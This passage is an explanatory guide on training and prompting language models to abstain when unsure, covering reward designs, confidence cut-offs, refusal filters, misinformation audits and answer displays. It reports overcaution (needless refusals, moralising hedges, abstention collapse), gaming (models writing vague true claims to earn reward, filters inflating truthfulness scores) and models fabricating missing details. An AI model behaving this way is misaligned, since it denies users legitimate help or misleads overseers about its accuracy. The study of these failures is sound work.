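The museum can use its 300 replies for all these checks. Suppose staff read the 27 wrong replies and find that 11 rely on a poor source, 9 contain a wrong inference from a good source, and 7 come from the model's memory because the search found nothing useful. They also find 24 correct replies with a link that doesn't support the text. Making the model prefer the museum's own website could prevent up to 11 errors and reduce the share of wrong replies from 9% to about 5%. Repairing the 24 links wouldn't change that share, but it would let visitors who click them confirm what they read.

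## Make the model hold back when it is likely to be wrong

Seven of the museum's 27 wrong replies with search on came from the model's memory because the search had found nothing useful. "I don't know" would have been a better answer each time. A developer can encourage this answer by changing the prompt, checking each reply before the user sees it, or training the model. Changing the prompt takes the least work, so it makes sense to start there.

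### Change the prompt

The simplest prompt tells the model to reply "I don't know" when it doesn't know, but its effect is hard to predict. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried it on PopQA, whose 14,267 questions are often about obscure subjects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of them, GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%.

I-CALM, published in April 2026, is a longer prompt that asks for a confidence figure with each answer. It sets out a points scheme: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." After every abstention the model had to give its best guess, so the researchers could see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The table shows how GPT-5 mini responded as they added each part of the prompt.

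| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 96.5% | 52.3% |
| Confidence, and points for right and wrong answers | 84.8% | 48.6% |
| The same, plus 0.4 points for abstaining | 68.9% | 41.8% |
| The same, plus the principles | 56.4% | 35.5% |

Rewarding abstention reduced wrong answers more than penalising errors did. Without the principles, raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 left the share of wrong answers at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 28.5%, but the model then withheld about a third of its right answers instead of a tenth.

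The offer of points for abstaining probably signals to GPT-5 mini that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. This fits Moon's finding that mentioning abstention had more effect than the stated threshold. The model was evidently not calculating its expected score. Under the original scheme, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 70%. A penalty of 100 raises that threshold to 99.4%, yet the model answered about as often as before. When abstaining earned 40 points, no answer could be worth giving, but the model still gave many.

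Whether I-CALM beats the plain instruction depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave about 36 right and 20 wrong answers with I-CALM, and about 23 right and 6 wrong with the plain instruction. If each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, both score about 16. If each error loses 3 points, I-CALM scores about −24 and the plain instruction about +3. On the harder SimpleQA Verified, I-CALM made almost no difference to GPT-5 mini, and 87% of the model's answers were wrong with or without it.

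### Check the answer before showing it

Checking answers after the model produces them doesn't require changing the model. The check that takes the least compute asks the model for a confidence figure and withholds answers that fall below a cut-off. When Zong and colleagues set the cut-off so that GPT-5 mini answered as many questions as it had with I-CALM, 32.3% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 35.5% with I-CALM. For the Gemini and Llama models, I-CALM did better than the cut-off.

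GPT-5 mini's cut-off withheld about 35 wrong answers and 8 right ones per 100 questions. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on GPT-5 withheld wrong and right answers in a similar ratio, but it needs much more computation. Either check is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a right one. The checks were tested on different models and questions, so developers should compare them on their own questions before choosing the two-answer check.

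### Train on examples of "I don't know"

The early training method showed the model when to abstain. According to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), it first finds the questions the model gets wrong, then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the reply to those questions is "I don't know". *R-Tuning* (2023) tested the method on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, and the trained models were more accurate on the questions they did answer.

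Models trained with "I don't know" labels can also become far too cautious. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked each training question 256 times and used the label only if every reply was wrong. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8% across four tests. The labels show which questions to decline, but they don't specify how many right answers it is worth losing to avoid a wrong one.

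### Use rewards that make caution pay

Reinforcement learning can include that comparison in the reward. Ordinary training for accuracy gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A three-way reward, the kind that *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses, turns the scoring rule behind the answering threshold into a training signal:

R = 1 if right, 0 if the model abstains, −L if wrong

*Honesty over Accuracy* suggests setting L, the cost of an error, at 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

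A different kind of reward has the model always answer and state its confidence, q. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR:

R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the model earns the most reward on average by stating its true chance of being right. The table gives the expected reward for each reply.

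| Reward | Reply | 30% chance of being right | 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Answer | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Three-way, L = 1 | Answer | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Three-way, L = 9 | Answer | −6.00 | −1.00 |
| | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| RLCR | Answer and state the true chance | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| | Answer and state 90% | −0.27 | 0.63 |

The accuracy reward favours guessing at both 30% and 80% confidence. The three-way reward with L = 1 favours abstaining at 30% and answering at 80%, while L = 9 favours abstaining at both. RLCR favours answering with an accurate confidence figure. The product can then withhold answers below any cut-off, which the developer can change later without retraining the model.

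Some proper scoring rules would not work in place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. Under RLCR, which uses the Brier score, a deliberate error also earns 0, but an honest attempt has a positive expected reward.

Wei, Yang and colleagues compared three training methods on two small models, without search. The figures are averages over four tests.

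| Training | Qwen2.5-7B right | Qwen2.5-7B wrong | Llama 3.1 8B right | Llama 3.1 8B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 22.7% | 61.4% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| "I don't know" examples | 9.8% | 11.3% | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| Accuracy reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Three-way reward, L = 1 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

With the three-way reward, Llama lost about one right answer for every 30 errors it avoided, a far better ratio than any of the prompts or checks above achieved. The accuracy reward almost eliminated abstention. Training a model to reason can have a similar effect. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a finding from AbstentionBench that this training worsened abstention by 24% on average.

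Training Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR made its confidence figures much better calibrated and barely reduced its accuracy. On questions that came with supporting passages, some of which the researchers had removed, the RLCR model got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% for the model trained with the accuracy reward. The RLCR model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. On six other tests, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46.

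### Train the model or train a selector?

A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026). They tried four reinforcement learning recipes, with three training runs each. The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights, which they trained on 8,000 of the model's own answers to predict whether each was right. After calibrating its estimates on 500 more questions, they showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold.

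A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, where t is the threshold. The results below are averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The training questions came from TriviaQA. The test of whether the methods also worked on other questions used NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google.

| Method | TriviaQA answered | Wrong among those answered | Score per 100, TriviaQA | Score per 100, NQ-Open |
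|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement learning recipe | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | −2.3 |
| Calibrated P(True) cut-off, no training | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| Never answer | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the untrained cut-off and got fewer of them wrong. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the untrained cut-off released only 2 of 2,000. Training a selector took about 40 minutes, compared with two hours for a reinforcement learning run. On NQ-Open, however, every method did worse than never answering.

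The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive because the differences between recipes changed direction from one training run to the next. Each run used only 504 questions, so the study doesn't show that larger efforts would fail. It does identify an obstacle in how training compares several replies to the same question. If every reply gives an answer instead of abstaining, a higher threshold lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the model learns nothing about caution from the comparison.

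Tying the reward to the stated threshold also did not make the model follow it. When Terven and colleagues raised the threshold from 65% to 85%, coverage fell by 2.0 percentage points in the models trained this way and by 2.2 in those trained with a fixed penalty. For a developer with a modest budget, the selector is the better first choice if its training questions resemble users' questions.

### How caution training fails

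The most extreme failure is a model that abstains on nearly everything, which *KARL* (2026) calls an "abstention trap". Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its training questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and L is 4.5. Answering everything scores −1.48 per question, abstaining on everything scores 0, and answering only the easy half scores 0.23. The third policy is best, but the model can also raise its score quickly by becoming less willing to answer any question, including the easy ones.

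Once the model rarely answers, training has few right answers to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training signal is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the chance of answering. This factor is 0.25 when a is 50% but only 0.001 when a is 0.1%. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its effect shrinks by the same factor, so they can't rely on it to get the model answering again.

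One experiment produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions that the model could mostly answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The average reward rises towards zero during a collapse, so training appears to be going well unless developers also track coverage, the share of questions the model answers. They should track both.

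A common form of reinforcement learning also rescales the rewards within each group of replies. If only one reply in the group is an answer, its rescaled reward is the same whether L is 1 or 9. The model then learns a threshold of 50%, whatever threshold the developer intended.

Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, as RLCR does, and applying the threshold only in the finished product. They also give correctness more weight. Under RLCR, raising the chance of being right from 5% to 6% increases the expected reward by only 0.0011, and doubling the weight on correctness makes that increase about ten times as large. With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers measured the model's confidence from activity inside the network, so stated confidence may work less well. *UCPO* instead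 proposes rescaling the rewards for answers and abstentions separately.

Training can also damage the model's knowledge, or teach caution that applies only to familiar questions. Suppose the museum tests three trained versions of its model, with these invented results:

| Version | Visitor questions answered | Right when told to guess | Wrong among answers on a new subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 87% | 30% |
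| A | 4% | 86% | – |
| B | 80% | 71% | 14% |
| C | 85% | 87% | 29% |

Version A has collapsed but has kept its knowledge. Version B has lost knowledge, because its accuracy falls even when it has to guess. Version C holds back on questions about the museum but not on questions about the new subject. An ordinary test that allows abstention would miss the problems with B and C.

Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 worked examples before RLCR training on mathematics. It had the best calibration of all the versions they trained, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because the fine-tuning caused it to lose knowledge. The weak NQ-Open scores are an example of caution that doesn't transfer. Size may help models balance caution and usefulness. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate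 rewards for abstaining reduced errors without severe losses, particularly in larger models.

### Models that recall few facts

A developer could give a model very few facts to memorise, instead of teaching it to recognise when its memory is unreliable. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced most names of people, places, organisations and events in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model could still learn grammar and how to follow an argument. When the model is used, software replaces the names in the question and any supplied text, then restores the original names in the answer.

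The researchers trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether their training text contained names. The table shows results for a pair with 1.7 billion weights.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled without any supplied text | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Score on Google users' questions, with retrieved Wikipedia text | 35.7% | 44.9% |
| Abstentions on those questions | 11% | 19% |
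| Unsupported answers when given a search tool | 21.5% | 13.2% |

The results suggest that removing names makes a model rely more on the text it receives. But the researchers used models with at most 3 billion weights and fine-tuned them separately for each test, so the advantage may not hold for a large assistant.

This model would be much less useful as a writing tool. If a user asked for a toast with a joke about Napoleon, or a short story set in Lisbon, the model would receive only a placeholder for the person or place and would need to search before writing. It might also have trouble naming a new character, because the software can restore only names that it has already replaced. The study did not test creative writing. The design would suit a tool that answers questions about a company's documents better than it would suit a general assistant.

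### Does caution harm drafting, coding or fiction?

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, measured the side effects of training Qwen3-8B to be truthful. A reply earned a reward of 1 if a second model found no contradiction between it and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also earned 1, so the reward alone favoured abstaining on every uncertain question. The penalty for drifting from the original model kept the trained model answering. They also tried a reward based on the share of a reply's claims that the pages supported.

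| Test | Before | Reward for no contradictions | Reward for share of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long replies | 61.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 87.2 | 85.2 | 88.7 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 83.5 | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.8 | 93.4 | 92.2 |

Coding and mathematics performance hardly changed, probably because the training prompts had little to do with either. Chat quality depended on the reward. When the reward was the share of supported claims, the model learned to write vague, obviously true statements or to add correct but irrelevant ones. When the model was rewarded for responses with no contradictions, its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6. Training a model to be cautious can therefore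 leave its factual writing intact, or even improve it.

Chen and colleagues also found that when the penalty for drifting was too weak, the model gave very short, uninformative replies. They stopped training whenever any usefulness score fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why usefulness fell only slightly. A developer who copies the reward without that rule may see larger drops.

None of their tests measured fiction, where the conflict should be strongest. A story in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo would receive a reward of 0 because it contradicts the web pages. Prompts carry a similar risk, since an instruction to make no assumptions without evidence also applies when a user asks for a ghost story. It is probably safest to apply caution rewards and prompts only to factual requests, and to include some fiction in training with a reward for good writing.

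The museum, which also uses its model to write stories for children, could check this with 200 story requests. It would generate the stories before and after training and count how many in each set contain a disclaimer or an "I don't know". It would also ask readers to choose between the two versions of each story without telling them which came from the trained model. If disclaimers rose from 1 story to 15, the caution would have spread too far. The museum should also ask a factual question after each story to check that the model becomes cautious again.

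## Set the limits of refusal

Training a model to detect gaps in its knowledge won't fix a flawed refusal rule. Such a rule may come from the model's training, an operator's instructions or a classifier (a separate program that screens each prompt before it reaches the model). Well-judged abstention mostly withholds answers that would have been wrong, whereas a refusal can withhold information the model has. Ending a needless refusal requires narrowing the rule, improving the classifier or giving approved users more access.

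SimpleQA and many similar tests record both refusals and abstentions as "not attempted", because the grader only compares each reply with an answer key. Ravikumar recommends scoring safety refusals separately, on safety tests.

### A filter can make a model look more truthful

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 science questions, 50 of which concern dangerous chemicals and are unusually hard. The developer then adds a filter that blocks all 50.

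| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 140 | 120 |
| Wrong | 40 | 15 |
| Not attempted | 20 | 65 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Error rate | 20% | 7.5% |
| Correct given attempted | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| Net score | 50 | 52.5 |

The error rate falls by more than 60%, and even the net score rises, but the model's knowledge hasn't changed. With or without the filter, it gets 120 of the other 150 questions right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 15. The developer should compare the two versions on those 150 questions and report refusals in a separate column. The filter may still be worth having, but only because of the harm it prevents.

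### Claude Fable 5 and the model that answered for it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flagged questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. API customers got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

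Evaluators therefore had to decide whose answers to count. Artificial Analysis published blended scores, which include the replies from Opus 4.8. Its average fallback rate of about 8% hides how concentrated the effect was. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and it scored the model in two ways:

| Vals AI test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Refusals count as failures |
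|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The gap on GPQA Diamond implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions. Fable therefore answered at most 62% itself, and must have got at least 89% of those right. The 55.56% score is a useful measure of how much of Fable's scientific knowledge an API customer could get with the fallback off, but a poor estimate of how much science Fable knew.

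A "pure" score covers only the tasks that Fable handled alone. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards diverted the work to Opus 4.8. Those tasks may be harder or easier than the rest, so a pure score is comparable only with other models' scores on the same tasks. A company choosing a model should use the score that matches its own fallback setting.

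Anthropic changed part of this design within two days of the launch. It had planned to alter some requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user, but after complaints it made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible instead. Later versions are harder to compare. On AA-Omniscience, the share of questions that got neither a right nor a wrong answer fell from 12.6% with Fable 5 to 9.0% with Fable 5.1, but this combined score doesn't show whether the classifiers flagged fewer questions or the models abstained less. Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, so the 8% figure may not apply to Fable 5.2.

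### Did fewer refusals spread more false news?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested the leading chatbots since July 2024. According to Euronews (2025), its testers write three prompts about each of ten false claims: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. They give these prompts to ten chatbots and mark each of the 300 replies as repeating the claim, debunking it or giving no response.

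NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot replies repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes this to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about current events but also exposed them to propaganda sites.

Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how one scores a non-response. NewsGuard (2025) also publishes a "fail rate" that counts non-responses as failures, and this improved from 49% to 35%. If a debunk scores 1, a non-response 0 and a repeated falsehood −L, the 2025 chatbots do better only when L is below about 0.8. An earlier NewsGuard audit of Russian disinformation shows the opposite way of counting. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives,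 new research shows* reports that 389 of its 570 replies contained no misinformation, but 144 of those were refusals and only 245 corrected the claim. (For a malicious prompt, such as a request to write up the falsehood as news, a refusal may be the right reply.)

The months in between help test the explanation. The December figures come from NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), and the March and July 2025 figures come from later editions. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) gives the full count for June.

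| Month | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Fewer refusals can't be the main cause of the rise in false claims. By December 2024, non-responses had fallen by 9 points and false claims had risen by 22, so the newly answered prompts would explain less than half of the rise even if every answer to them was false. Over the next seven months, non-responses fell by another 17 points, but false claims halved. A rough calculation for the whole year supports the same conclusion. In August 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18 of every 69 answers, or 26%. If they had answered the remaining prompts and repeated the claim at the same rate, the total would have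 risen from 18% to 26%, which leaves 9 points of the 17-point rise unexplained.

The evidence on search is mixed. Talbot and Olson traced one failure that began in June 2025, when social media posts used a flight-tracking screenshot to suggest that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The Telegraph and News.com.au carried the story, the airline denied it, and six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. But according to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of them a year later. Neither fewer refusals nor the addition of search explains that change, because Perplexity was already a search product in 2024 and had not refused any of the claims. The sources it found may have become worse, or the claims harder to check.

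The choice of claims probably affects the results a lot, because each claim accounts for a tenth of the replies and NewsGuard picks new ones for each round. The share of false replies rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, and neither refusals nor search is likely to explain such a quick change. To measure the effect of search, an evaluator would have to send the same prompts on the same day with search on and off.

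The series is now quarterly. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the share of false claims at more than 28% across 11 chatbots. NewsGuard supplies the results of its May 2026 round only on request. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, compared six chatbots with four search engines on 30 questions based on propaganda. The chatbots failed less often, even though the scoring was lenient towards the search engines, which failed only if the relevant links on the first page offered nothing but false information.

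### Blocking election and health questions

A developer can avoid errors on a sensitive subject by having the model refuse questions about it. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in 2024 most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics. A milder option is to redirect the user to another source. That year Google's Gemini answered election questions by suggesting a Google search, and ChatGPT sent Americans who asked how to vote to the website CanIVote.org.

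Suppose 1,000 people ask how to register to vote, and the model would tell 920 of them the right thing and mislead 80. If it redirects them all, and 600 follow the link and find the answer, nobody is misled but 400 people learn nothing. The redirect avoids 80 errors and loses 320 right answers, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is plausible for a wrong deadline, although somebody who gives up may miss the deadline as well. (The section on auditing covers a 2026 test of voting answers.)

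Refusing to answer health questions can do harm when time is short. For example, a parent may ask at night whether a child's fever needs urgent attention and be told only to see a doctor. Filters that block whole topics also block harmless questions, such as who won the US election of 1876 or how vaccines work. A developer could instead block only the few questions where errors are both likely and serious, and let the model answer the rest with a link to an official source.

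### Questions that need a different answer

Models should reply to some questions without answering them as asked. In 2025, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta collected more than 35,000 such questions in AbstentionBench, along with questions that models should answer normally. They sorted the 20 datasets into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, facts that may have changed, subjective questions, missing details and unclear intentions. One question is about how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but it leaves out the dog's weight, so a good reply is to ask for it.

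In this evaluation, any reply that avoids a definite answer counts as an abstention, including one that corrects a false premise or answers only part of the question. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Across 20 models, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. A small model graded the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so modest differences between models mean little.

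The 24% drop in abstention after reasoning training, mentioned earlier, is an average across two reasoning models, each compared with the ordinary model it came from. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the researchers had made problems unsolvable by deleting the information before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy on solvable problems rose, but its abstention did not improve and it sometimes abstained less. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

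In Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published each stage of post-training, abstention dropped at the stage that used reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A likely cause is that this training rewards a definite final answer. Ravikumar describes a similar effect in a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues, in which training on school mathematics made models more likely to call software tools they didn't have.

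Researchers disagree about why models fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues think the models can't reason properly about uncertainty, and expect a better prompt to help but not solve the problem. Yet they also found doubts in the models' written reasoning that were missing from the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. If that is right, much of the problem lies in getting from that recognition to the final answer, and prompts or modest training should help a lot. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt that described when to abstain did raise abstention, with little increase in needless abstentions.

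Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests, and there are signs of progress. One question in the NPR test was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, and pro-Kremlin accounts had blamed Ukraine. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the false premise. But the shelling was widely reported, and a false premise about an obscure event is harder to catch.

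### Too much hedging is also a failure

A reply can contain the right answer but include so many warnings that the answer is hard to find. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports a "wet blanket" score for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Another model held about 2,900 test sessions with Sonnet 5, and a judge model scored them. Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests about as often as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but had a slightly worse wet blanket score. Anthropic suggests a link with Sonnet 5's lower sycophancy, since a model may start to lecture people when it stops flattering them. The scores depend on the scenarios Anthropic chose, so they are useful only for comparing models.

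Frequent abstention is a separate matter. Sonnet 5 declined 26.6% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, compared with 5.7% for Mythos 5. But compared with Sonnet 4.6, it gave about 2 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 8.5 fewer wrong ones, which is a good exchange for most uses. (Anthropic warns that a fault in the training run may have affected these results.)

The wet blanket score measures tone, so a developer also needs to check whether the model hedges wrong answers much more often than right ones. Suppose a model hedges 60 of every 100 right answers and 63 of every 100 wrong ones. Readers can't use those hedges to decide what to check, and will probably learn to skip them. If it hedged 10 of every 100 right answers and 60 of every 100 wrong ones, the hedges would help readers decide which answers to check.

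### Refuse, answer in part or refer

Suppose a visitor asks the museum's model how much arsenic is in an old stuffed bird at home, and how to clean the bird. Taxidermists used arsenic as a preservative for many years, but a crude filter might treat this as a question about poison.

| Reply | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | "I can't help with that." | The visitor may brush the bird and breathe in the dust |
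| Partial answer | "Old mounts often contain arsenic, so don't touch or brush it. I can't tell how much is in yours." | The visitor still can't clean it |
| Referral | "Our conservation staff can advise you." | It helps only if the visitor calls and somebody answers |

The partial answer and the referral work best together here, since the visitor gets the urgent advice at once and the rest later. A full refusal suits questions where any useful detail would help somebody do serious harm, such as how to poison a person without leaving traces. The model should say that it won't answer, so that nobody mistakes the refusal for a lack of knowledge.

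Partial answers require more capability from the model. Ravikumar reports a 2026 experiment by Suleymanov and colleagues in which 13 models had to revise passages that revealed sensitive information. GPT-5 rewrote the passages, making its answers 110 characters longer on average, and still scored 8.58 out of 10 for usefulness. Smaller models cut their answers by 50–73%, often leaving little of use. A product built on a small model may do better with a referral that staff wrote in advance.

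### Test both kinds of mistake

A test that contains only dangerous or unanswerable questions rewards a model for refusing everything. The museum could instead write 200 pairs of similar questions, where the model should answer one question in each pair normally and handle the other differently. "Why did taxidermists use arsenic?" could be paired with a request for help with a poisoning, and "When does the Saturday garden tour start?" with "When does the tour start?" For each question that needs different handling, staff should note the right response, such as refusing, correcting the premise or asking which tour the visitor means. Replying "I don't know" to a question with a false premise avoids repeating the error but leaves the visitor misinformed, so it should earn only partial credit. Staff should also record whether the model, a filter or a fallback model produced each reply.

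Suppose three versions of the product give these results:

| | Original | Cautious | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions withheld, out of 200 | 4 | 60 | 12 |
| Problem questions answered as asked, out of 200 | 110 | 30 | 40 |
| Recall (problem questions held back) | 45% | 85% | 80% |
| Precision (share of held-back questions that were problems) | 96% | 74% | 93% |

The cautious version's precision of 74% comes from a test in which half the questions are problem questions, and real visitors ask far fewer. If they make up 50 of every 1,000 questions, the cautious version will withhold 285 ordinary answers and the revised version 57. By choosing the cautious version, the museum would catch two or three more problem questions but lose 228 more good answers. That is worthwhile only if those few questions could get somebody badly hurt.

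## Choose what the user sees: search, sources, wording and warnings

Even the museum's revised model will give some wrong answers, and visitors have to decide which answers to believe. The display affects that decision, because people treat the same sentence about a vase differently depending on whether it appears with a link, a percentage, a hedge or nothing at all.

### Judge a display by people's decisions

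A review of studies of AI advice by the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026) distinguishes skepticism (noticing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (using it in a decision). A display can change one of these without changing the others. For example, someone may doubt an answer, have no time to check it and follow it anyway. Developers should therefore measure how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, as well as how much they say they trust the product.

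A display helps if it lowers trust mainly in the wrong answers, but not if it lowers trust in every answer equally. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a stern warning makes users reject 20 answers at random. On average, they avoid 2 errors and lose 18 right answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more made worse decisions when it was wrong, but not when it was right.

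### Search by default or on request

A product can search the web automatically before it answers, or give users a button to request a search. The best evidence on this choice is indirect. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes/no medical questions. All of them could use the internet, and most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight.

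People without the AI searched the web themselves for about 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who saw its plain replies. Access to the AI raised the share of correct decisions from 78% to 89% when the AI was right, but cut it from 65% to 33% when the AI was wrong. People who already have an answer seldom look further, so few would probably press a search button.

Searching every time slows replies, and users notice delays. The museum could search by default only for the riskier questions it identified earlier and skip the search for widely repeated facts. If the software can tell the two groups apart, this would slow only 40% of replies and still cover 91% of the expected errors. The display should also state when an answer comes from the model's memory because the search found nothing useful.

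### Sources and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) tested the effects of sources and explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI answered half of the questions correctly. Its replies came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

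The first two columns of figures below show how often people gave the same answer as the AI. The third shows the share of correct decisions in the experiment, and the last shows what that share would be if the AI were right 90% of the time and people agreed with it at the same rates.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions, AI right 50% of the time | Correct decisions, AI right 90% of the time |
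|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. (With no explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

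Which display is best depends on the AI's accuracy. Sources alone did best in the experiment, but for an AI that is right 90% of the time, sources with an explanation do better. Somebody who accepted every answer from that AI would be right 90% of the time, well above any figure in the last column. The calculation shows how much accuracy users can lose by being suspicious of answers in general, though it exaggerates the loss, because regular users of such a product would probably learn to accept more of its answers.

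### How often people open the sources

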